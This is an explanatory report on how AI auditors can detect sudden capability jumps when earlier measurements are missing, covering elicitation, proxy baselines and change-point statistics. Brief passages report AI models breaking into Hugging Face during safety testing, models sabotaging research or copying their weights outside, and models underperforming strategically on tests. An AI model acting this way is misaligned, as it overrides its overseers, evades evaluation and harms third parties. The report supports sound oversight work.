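# Detecting capability jumps in AI audits when early measurements are missing

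## What a baseline does in an AI audit and how it goes missing

In an AI audit, people from outside an AI company examine its models and practices. Auditors want to know whether a model could help somebody break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also want to know whether models have recently become more capable in a sudden jump. To detect a jump, they have to compare today's test score with one or more earlier measurements, called the baseline. Often the baseline does not exist, or the company that has it keeps it private. What an auditor can conclude without a baseline depends partly on statistics and partly on the rules that AI companies work under.

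### Who tests, and what a test measures

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word "audit" more strictly. They require the auditor to have deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. The auditor must also verify specific claims, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, and evaluate a model or the organisation behind it by measuring its properties. They judge that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The outside testing that did exist was looser and voluntary for companies. Most testers could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and they tested it once. The developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

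The testers include specialist groups such as METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, as well as government bodies in Britain and the United States. Some of them have since gained more access to the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI started a pilot with four outside groups in November, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

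The basic instrument of an AI audit is the capability evaluation, which scores what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out the model's full ability. In METR's (2024) guidelines for elicitation, the tester splits the tasks into a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. On the development set, the tester gives the model the best tools available and watches where it fails. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little extra training would remove the refusal. The tester repairs these or counts the run as a success. Others look real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, and the tester counts them as failures if an honest effort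 to fix them does not help. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

A tester who skips these steps gets a score that is too low, and two teams can get quite different scores from the same model. METR therefore also advised testers to run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the result matches what they would expect, which gives them a small baseline for the test rather than for the model.

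### From training checkpoint to release

A developer builds a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that a later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Staff may then use the model internally well before the public can use it.

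Until recently, outside testing often came at the end of this sequence, on the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes and rejects this practice. The best-known argument against it is in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). METR reasoned that pre-release testing suits cars and toys because their main risk is to the buyer, but that it comes too late to prevent the harm a powerful AI model can cause while still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, and employees may secretly misuse the model. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside hardware.

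Theft is a major concern in the argument because it is hard to undo. A company that finds a problem can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but somebody could still steal the weights. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast what their next models would be able to do. It also wanted them to keep testing before release, and it acknowledged that keeping a model's abilities secret gives some protection.

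Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative during safety testing. Apollo Research points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, since it happened much earlier in development.

Earlier testing also produces baselines, a benefit METR did not stress. A developer that tests checkpoints gets a dated series of scores for each model instead of a single score at release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders send a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its own checkpoints while training continues, so that testing does not delay the release. Apollo wants to catch models that conceal their aims. Tracking capabilities would require different tests, but the same arrangement would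 work. OpenAI's pilot is a step towards it. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors receive model checkpoints, and the first assessments concern models in training and internal use.

### Three kinds of alarm

An auditor can set three kinds of alarm on a score. A level alarm goes off when the score passes a fixed threshold. A gain alarm goes off when the score exceeds an earlier model's by more than a set amount. A pace alarm goes off when scores rise faster than they used to. Anthropic has used one set at twice the earlier pace.

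Suppose an auditor tests a company's newest model in December and it scores 62 out of 100. The level alarm is set at 60. The gain alarm is set at 15 points above the company's June model. The pace alarm goes off if the gain since June is more than twice the gain over the six months before June. Here are four invented histories that all end at 62.

| Previous December | June | This December | Level alarm | Gain alarm | Pace alarm |
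|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 62 | on | off | off |
| 20 | 41 | 62 | on | on | off |
| 50 | 52 | 62 | on | off | on |
| 28 | 32 | 62 | on | on | on |

An auditor who has only the 62 knows that the level alarm is on, but the gain and pace alarms are undefined because both require subtracting an earlier score. The June score would settle the gain alarm but leave the pace alarm undefined, because comparing two paces takes three scores. The older score is even less useful by itself. An auditor who knows that the company scored 50 a year ago but has no June score cannot tell the first history from the third, and only the third should set off the pace alarm.

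Relying on level alarms alone would be simpler, but someone would have to know which level is dangerous, and the alarm would give no warning until a model reached it. Some triggers that look like level alarms also depend on a baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested new tests whenever a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, and the previous best is an earlier measurement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that partial access to a model's internals might suit releases with significant capability jumps, and full access those with step changes. This proposal also depends on a baseline, because someone has to establish that there was a jump before the auditor gets the access that would help to measure it.

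### How the earlier measurement goes missing

Sometimes a baseline is missing because nobody tested the earlier model, so whoever tests its successor has no earlier result to compare with. A developer may regard a model as too minor to test in full. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Google said that it would give a fuller report "once per model family", according to Fortune. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven developers, it listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1.

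However, a missing report does not prove that a company ran no tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, replied to critics that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations. According to Fortune (2025), he gave no details of the results. Outsiders were similarly unsure about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released with a safety document only for a sibling model. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, offered a bet that OpenAI had not tested the Pro version as thoroughly as its sibling, but could not confirm this. Unlike the public, an auditor who can see the company's files can tell whether a measurement was never taken or just not shared.

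Pretraining loss is the most telling example of an unshared baseline. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a bend in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times faster than before. For about nine months after the bend, outsiders had no such series that could have set off a pace alarm. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve in December and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

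A baseline can also exist but be useless. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a comparison of safety reports on older models, found that Anthropic gave scores for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, while Google gave scores for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Either choice is reasonable, but if a developer tests one model with safeguards on and the next with them off, the score can jump even though the underlying ability has not changed. Testing in the opposite order can hide a real gain. Rushed testing also makes a baseline less reliable. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may also underperform on a test, in some cases strategically.

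The remaining possibility is that the developer measured the model properly and later deleted its weights. The old score stays valid for the old test, but once auditors move to a harder test, or learn to elicit more from models of that generation, they need to run the old model again and cannot. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that independent replication needs stable access to models that newer ones have replaced. If a company keeps the weights but closes off access, outside testers can't run the model either, though the company can reverse that decision.

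### Ordinary reasons for the gap

Most of these gaps have ordinary explanations, including cost. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Testers also have little time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Charnock and colleagues found access periods ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days, and note that longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time. Apollo Research adds that testing the final checkpoint delays the release for as long as the test lasts.

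Baselines can also go missing because developers keep measurements secret. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki judged publication worth that disadvantage, which would have existed whether or not the curve had a bend in it.

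A baseline can also be missing because the right test did not yet exist. A test written this year comes with no scores for last year's models, even if their developers tested them diligently at the time. Axios reported that many models now score so high on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer separate them, and Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to measure its models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

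### Whether anyone has hidden a jump

No one appears to have documented a case in which a developer withheld a baseline to hide a jump. The known cases are late or missing reports, and no public evidence shows that motive behind them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual report on how it had tested the model, and supplied a simplified six-page version three weeks later. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025). But Google was telling customers at the time that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", which suggests it was not trying to conceal a gain. Outsiders know about the acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures because OpenAI published them.

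This record is weaker evidence of good conduct than it may look. Developers have strong commercial reasons to advertise the gains of a model they are selling. They would have a stronger motive to hide gains in a model that only their own staff use, which is also where outsiders see least. A company that withholds a score also withholds most of the evidence that could show why. Outside testers are poorly placed to press for that evidence. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

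## What can be inferred when no early measurement exists

An auditor without a baseline can still work out limits on how large a jump could have been, and can sometimes estimate the missing score from other evidence, though neither is as good as a measurement taken at the time.

### How a small baseline limits later testing

Suppose a developer tested its June model on n₀ items, and an auditor tests the December model on n₁ other items of the same kind. Each answer is right or wrong, and s is the standard deviation of a single result. An average of n results has a variance of s²/n. When the auditor subtracts the June average from the December average, the variances add:

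variance of the measured gain = s²/n₀ + s²/n₁ = s²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The auditor can change only n₁. More testing in December shrinks the second term towards zero, but the developer's June testing fixed the first term, so the variance never falls below s²/n₀.

Suppose the June model answered 30% of 50 items correctly. The standard deviation of one result, s, is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46, and dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 6.5 points. For a test at the usual 5% level to detect a gain 80% of the time, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows what the auditor gets by testing more in December, assuming for simplicity that s is the same for both models.

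| December items | Standard error of the gain | Smallest gain found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 points | 26 points |
| 200 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 19 points |
| Unlimited | 6.5 points | 18 points |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first few hundred items. The developer would have needed about 660 items in June to detect a 5-point gain reliably, and can add them in December only if the old weights still exist.

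Reusing the June items helps somewhat. An item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels if the auditor has the old results for each item. The remaining noise shrinks only as the number of early items grows. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for checking whether models do better on published test questions than on reworded ones, uses a margin for paired comparisons that needs no assumption about how the results are distributed. The margin is √(2 ln(2/α)/n), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of items. With 50 items and a 5% error rate, it is 38 points in either direction. The paper reports both this margin and the ordinary, narrower interval because the wider margin holds at any sample size but can be too wide to be useful.

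If the developer tested nothing in June, n₀ is zero and the formula has no finite value. Every possible June score fits the December result equally well, so in statistical terms the data do not identify the jump. Further testing in December only makes the December score more precise.

### Why a trend needs several early models

A pace alarm depends on slopes, and the sample size for estimating a slope is the number of models tested. Successive models scatter around any trend line because they differ in data, design and luck. Testing one model on ten thousand items measures its score very precisely, but doesn't show how far the model falls from the line.

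Opoku and Banahene's experiments suggest how much results can vary by chance alone. They trained small open models many times on the same mixtures of data, changing only the random seed, and counted each trained model as one observation, however many questions it answered. They measured how much better each model did on published wording than on new wording. The standard deviation of this advantage across seeds was 1.6 points in one model family and 6.1 in another. In the second family, they deliberately leaked test questions into the training data and measured an effect of about 4 points, but ten runs per condition were too few to distinguish it from zero.

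The number of early models also determines how well an auditor can estimate the scatter. A straight line always fits two models exactly, so two models can't show how far scores usually fall from the line. Three models leave one spare observation, and the standard 95% margin is then 12.7 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for five models and about 2 for a large sample. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the scores lie about 2 points off the line. With three early models, the auditor can estimate the yearly pace only to within 36 points either way, which is too imprecise to be useful, but with five the margin falls to 4 points. A change of slope is even harder to establish because the later line has its own error.

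Real audits rely on similarly few data points. METR had only six when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* calls that estimate "pretty speculative". In its 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also acknowledges that its trend line contains few data points, but argues that the line has been steady enough for a meaningful departure to show.

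### Bounds on the missing score

Even when the data do not identify a jump, they may rule out jumps of some sizes. In the earlier invented example, the company's December model scored 62 and its June score is missing. The auditor can add assumptions one at a time and see which sizes each one rules out.

| Assumption added | Possible June score | Possible gain since June |
|---|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 100 | 0 to 100 | −38 to 62 |
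| Capability did not fall after June | 0 to 62 | 0 to 62 |
| The model of the previous December scored 50, and capability did not fall before June either | 50 to 62 | 0 to 12 |

The last row shows that the gain was at most 12 points. The gain alarm triggers only above 15, so it is off even though nobody measured the June model. The pace alarm is undecided, because it should be on if the June score was below 54 and off otherwise. If a smaller model from the same family scored 55 at the time, and the auditor accepts that the June model was at least as good, the pace alarm is off too.

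The result depends heavily on how close the known scores are. If the previous December's model had scored 20, the gain since June could be anywhere from 0 to 42 points, and an auditor could not tell whether either alarm should be triggered.

These bounds also treat the known scores as exact, which puts the maximum gain at 12 points. If each score comes from 200 items, sampling error raises the 95% upper bound to about 20 points, which is above the alarm threshold. With 2,000 items per score, the upper bound is just under 15 points.

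The assumption that capability never falls is plausible for a company's best models overall, but it can be wrong for a single evaluation. In Anthropic's safety report, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 69.4% of the complex tests in a compiler-writing task, and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 65.8%. An auditor who allows for a drop of up to 4 points at each step has to widen the possible gain in the last row to between −4 and 16 points, which leaves the gain alarm undecided again.

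### Putting a number on a proxy's error

When the bounds are too wide, the auditor needs a proxy baseline, which is an estimate of the missing score built from other models or records. Nobody can check this estimate against the score it replaces. *CleanScore* offers a useful approach from a related problem, measuring how much a model gains from having seen a published question. A model may score lower on a reworded version simply because that version is harder, and how the same model would have done without any exposure cannot be observed. *CleanScore* therefore measures the effect of rewording on private questions that no model could have seen, and assumes that the effect on the published questions differs from it by at most a stated amount, ρ.

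An auditor can treat a missing baseline in the same way. Let the December score lie between L₁ and U₁, and the proxy score between Lₚ and Uₚ. If the proxy differs from the true June score by no more than ρ, the gain lies between

L₁ − Uₚ − ρ and U₁ − Lₚ + ρ

If ρ is large enough, the result is wrong at most 5% of the time when each of the two intervals is wrong 2.5% of the time, because their error rates add. Opoku and Banahene fixed a range for ρ before they saw their results, which prevents an auditor from choosing the value that gives the answer they want.

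An auditor using a proxy can ask how large its error would have to be to change the result. Suppose the company's score a year ago was 20, so the bounds don't settle whether the gain alarm is on, and a proxy puts the June score at 41. Ignoring sampling error, the gain is 21 points, and the alarm is on as long as the proxy is wrong by less than 6 points. Some of the available proxies are much easier than others to defend as that accurate.

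### Older models from the same company

The most obvious proxy is the most recent earlier model that someone tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes comparisons with previously tested models as a common way to judge a new one. For example, developers use them to show that a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one they already consider safe.

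When an auditor substitutes an older model's score for a missing June score, the substitute is usually too low because it leaves out any progress the company made between that model and June. The auditor then overestimates the jump. The direction of this error is at least known, and its size grows with the age of the older model.

Differences in test conditions can cause errors in either direction, and a small technical fault is enough to create such a difference. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once, although they could handle a million. Anthropic still had Opus 4.6, so it could rerun the model and correct the old scores. An auditor with only a table of those scores would not have noticed the bug.

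The newer model may also have trained on the test. Opoku and Banahene leaked a hundred school mathematics questions into the training data of four models. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points on average relative to questions they had not leaked, which is more than the whole 21-point gain in the example. Accuracy also rose by 19 points on unseen rewordings of the leaked questions, so an auditor who checks for leaks by rewording the questions would miss most of the effect.

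General scores can also hide the gains an auditor is looking for. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models may perform similarly on general tests even though the newer one has improved in a narrow field relevant to a particular risk. An older model's score in general science is therefore weak evidence about what the June model could do in virology.

### Stitching different tests onto one scale

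Often the June model did take some tests, but not the one the auditor is using in December. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to connect them. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the project. Their method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on a single scale, using the equation

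score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the equation predicts a score of 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty. The curve is S-shaped, so an auditor learns little from a benchmark about models far above or below its level, which score near 100% or near zero. Educational testers use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different exams.

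Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The equation's predictions don't change if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are halved and every slope is doubled. To fix the scale, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index gives each model a 90% interval and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

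Fixing the scale once works only if shared tests or models link the results. Suppose the June model took tests A to D, the December model took tests E to H, and no other model took tests from both groups. The auditor could then add ten points to every capability and difficulty in one group without changing any predicted score, so the gap between June and December would remain undetermined. Models that took tests from both groups make the comparison possible, and having more of them makes it more reliable. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. But Anthropic says that the link between its internal scores and the public ones depends on a small number of shared tests and models, so its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

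To fill in a missing score, the auditor estimates C for the June model from the tests it took, then uses that estimate to predict its score on the test it didn't take. The result can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best models have since improved by 14 points a year, so the interval covers about four months of progress.

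How much this matters depends on the test. Epoch AI gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If the June model's capability lies between 137.5 and 142.5, an interval about as wide as o1-mini's, the equation predicts a score of 35% to 44% on WeirdML and 16% to 35% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML error, about 5 points either way, would just fit within the 6-point margin in the example, but the ARC-AGI error, about 10 points either way, would not. Scores on the steeper test change more with capability, which makes it better at separating similar models but also makes its missing scores harder to reconstruct.

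The scores also scatter around the curve. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 71% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 40, they explained 81%. The new and difficult benchmarks that auditors often most want to use are the least reliable, because few models score well on them and the fit tends to overestimate how hard they are. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview, whose capability score was uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it.

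Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. The method also cannot help with a model that nobody tested, since such a model has no scores to combine.

### Rivals' models

If a model has no scores, an auditor might use those of a competitor's model from the same month, which is reasonable when the leading companies' models are similarly capable. At the end of 2025, the ten models that Ho and colleagues rated most capable lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, on which the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. Substituting one of those models' scores for another's would therefore have caused an error of at most four or five months of progress. The auditor would need some other reason to believe the untested model belonged in that group.

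Companies also train for different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Using a Gemini programming score in place of a missing Claude score would therefore set the Claude baseline too low and overstate the jump.

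Mixing companies can also change an estimate of pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Including rivals' models corrects a bad baseline in the first case but introduces a new error in the second.

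### Computing power

If the auditor knows how much computing power went into the June model, they can also estimate its score from a scaling fit. Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher, so researchers fit a curve to the scores of small models to predict those of large ones. These predictions can be accurate under favourable conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes predictions for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. That would be well inside the 6-point margin in the example.

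*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts were useful when the smaller models were within a factor of about 100 of the target's computing power, and unreliable when they were further away. The study with the 3-point error also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy. This is a serious limitation for an auditor worried about a new ability, since earlier models may all have scored close to zero.

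The fit also has to come from models made in much the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year as training methods improve, though the figure could be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold. By their central estimate, capability rises by 0.3 units a year even with the same computing power, about half a year's progress at the frontier. An auditor who used a curve fitted to last year's models to estimate the June baseline would therefore set it too low and exaggerate the jump. Only the developer is likely to have small models made with the June training methods.

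*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that similar budgets can also produce quite different results, and examines what score developers can attain with a given budget after all later training. An auditor may find such a ceiling more useful than an average. If no developer could plausibly have scored above 45 with the June budget, a December score of 62 means a gain of at least 17, which sets off the gain alarm.

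### Training logs

A developer that skipped its capability evaluations may still have a record of pretraining loss, because it tracks loss during training. OpenAI's published series of loss figures uses one fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training, as Cotra and Denain note. The figures are comparable because they all use the same text. Kaplan says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

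A flat pretraining loss curve is poor evidence that a model's capabilities stayed the same, because it does not measure what the model learns after pretraining, which can be a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so an auditor with only the loss logs would have seen no jump. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress.

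A falling curve is better evidence of a gain, but it does not measure the gain in any particular skill. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, the units that models read, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

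Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could manipulate the measure. They suggest that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is. Manipulation is a bigger concern for a limit on future models than for old logs, which a developer had less reason to distort. Even without manipulation, comparing one company's logs with another's is difficult, as OpenAI's Pachocki also admits.

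Outsiders may not get to see such records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential details from other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot check.

### What staff remember

The last resort is to ask the people who used the model. In one Anthropic survey of 18 people, one thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, the share of the company holding the first view could be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as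 had happened with the previous model.

METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a negative answer. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

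Staff can also overestimate a model. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats this as very unlikely if it means the model had the same effect as everyone working four times as fast. In the first weeks of use, some employees said the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

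If impressions change this much within weeks, an interview in December is a poor way to recover a June score. The same people can be more helpful about dates and causes, such as when a new training method came into use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal performance data, computing power and staffing records. An auditor with access to such records can check people's memories against what was recorded at the time.

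## Change-point methods and what each needs to know about the past

An auditor who has a whole series of scores can use a change-point method, which looks for the moment when the level or growth rate of the series shifts. Many of these methods come from factories, where inspectors measure parts coming off the production line and want to know quickly when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. Inspectors use sequential tests, which are updated after each new observation and can raise an alarm at any time.

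Two numbers describe how well a sequential test works. The false-alarm interval is the average time it runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm. Making a test more sensitive shortens both. Every method compares new observations with older ones, but some require much more information about the older ones than others do.

### Page's CUSUM, step by step

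The best-known method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose an auditor tests a company's latest checkpoint every month. The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 4, and the auditor wants to detect an 8-point jump in the average.

Each month, the auditor first works out the log-likelihood ratio of the new score. This is the logarithm of how probable the score would be after the jump, divided by how probable it would be before. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, the ratio for a score x reduces to

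step = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) = (x − 54)/2

Here μ₀ is the old average, μ₁ is the new average and σ is the standard deviation. Scores above 54, the midpoint between the two averages, give a positive step and count as evidence of a jump.

The auditor then adds the step to a running sum, resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. Without the reset, months of ordinary scores would push the sum far below zero, and after a real jump it would have to climb all the way back before the alarm went off.

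Finally, the auditor compares the sum with a threshold. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that a threshold of log(1/α) gives a false-alarm interval of at least 1/α. For an interval of at least 100 months, the threshold is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. This guarantee is conservative, since the actual interval in the example is about 500 months.

The table shows the method applied to ten invented scores, which jump after the sixth. The sums continue past the alarm so the columns can be compared.

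| Month | Score | Step, baseline 50 | Sum, baseline 50 | Sum, baseline 52 | Sum, baseline 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −2.0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 55 | +0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 51 | −1.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 | 47 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 49 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 48 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 58 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | +3.0 | **5.0** | 3.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 57 | +1.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
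| 10 | 60 | +3.0 | 9.5 | **5.5** | 0 |

With the correct baseline of 50, the sum passes 4.6 in month 8, on the second score after the jump.

### The same scores with a worse baseline

Now suppose the auditor doesn't know the old average and estimates it from the first three scores, 50, 55 and 51, which average 52. An error of 2 points is ordinary, because the standard error of an average of three scores is 2.3. The auditor then looks for a jump from 52 to 60, which moves the midpoint to 56 and subtracts a point from every step. The alarm comes in month 10 instead of month 8. Over many such series, the average delay would rise from about three scores to about five.

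An error in the other direction causes false alarms. If the estimate had been 48, the interval between false alarms would have dropped from about 500 months to about 55.

In the last column, the auditor arrives after the jump and measures the baseline then. Suppose the measurement is exactly right, at 58. The auditor then looks for a jump to 66, so only scores above 62 count as evidence. The sum stays at zero, and later scores won't raise it, because the average step is −2, the same as before the jump with the correct baseline. The record looks the same as that of a company whose models have always scored 58.

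Factories avoid this problem by collecting a reference sample before monitoring starts. According to *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025), it is standard to assume that the old average and scatter are known or accurately estimated from such a sample. Lombard and Hawkins (2019) write in *CUSUM Average Run Length* that a CUSUM with an estimated baseline behaves quite differently from one with a known baseline unless the sample contains "many hundreds of readings". An auditor testing one checkpoint a month would need 25 years to collect 300 readings.

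The example also assumes that scores stay level when nothing unusual happens, whereas AI scores normally rise. If the average rose by a point a month from 50, it would pass the midpoint of 54 after four months and soon set off the alarm without any jump. The auditor can instead apply CUSUM to the distance between each score and a trend line, but estimating a trend takes more early scores than estimating a fixed average.

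### How quickly any test can react

Even with a perfect baseline, there is a limit to how quickly a test can detect a change. It depends on how different the scores are before and after, which statisticians measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = the average of log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over scores x drawn after the change

Here p₁(x) is the probability of score x after the change, and p₀(x) is its probability before. The divergence is the average CUSUM step after the change, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ before and after the change, the divergence equals the squared jump divided by 2σ². In the example, that is 64/32, or 2.

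In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that for long false-alarm intervals the best possible worst-case delay is approximately

log(false-alarm interval) / D

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) set out this result and its definitions in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. "Worst-case" covers every possible time of change and the least helpful run of scores before it. George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the shortest worst-case delay exactly. The formula fits how CUSUM works, since the sum has to climb to roughly the logarithm of the false-alarm interval and rises by D per score on average.

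| Size of jump | Divergence D | Delay, false-alarm interval of 100 | Delay, false-alarm interval of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2 | 2.3 scores | 4.6 scores |
| 4 points | 0.5 | 9.2 scores | 18 scores |
| 2 points | 0.125 | 37 scores | 74 scores |

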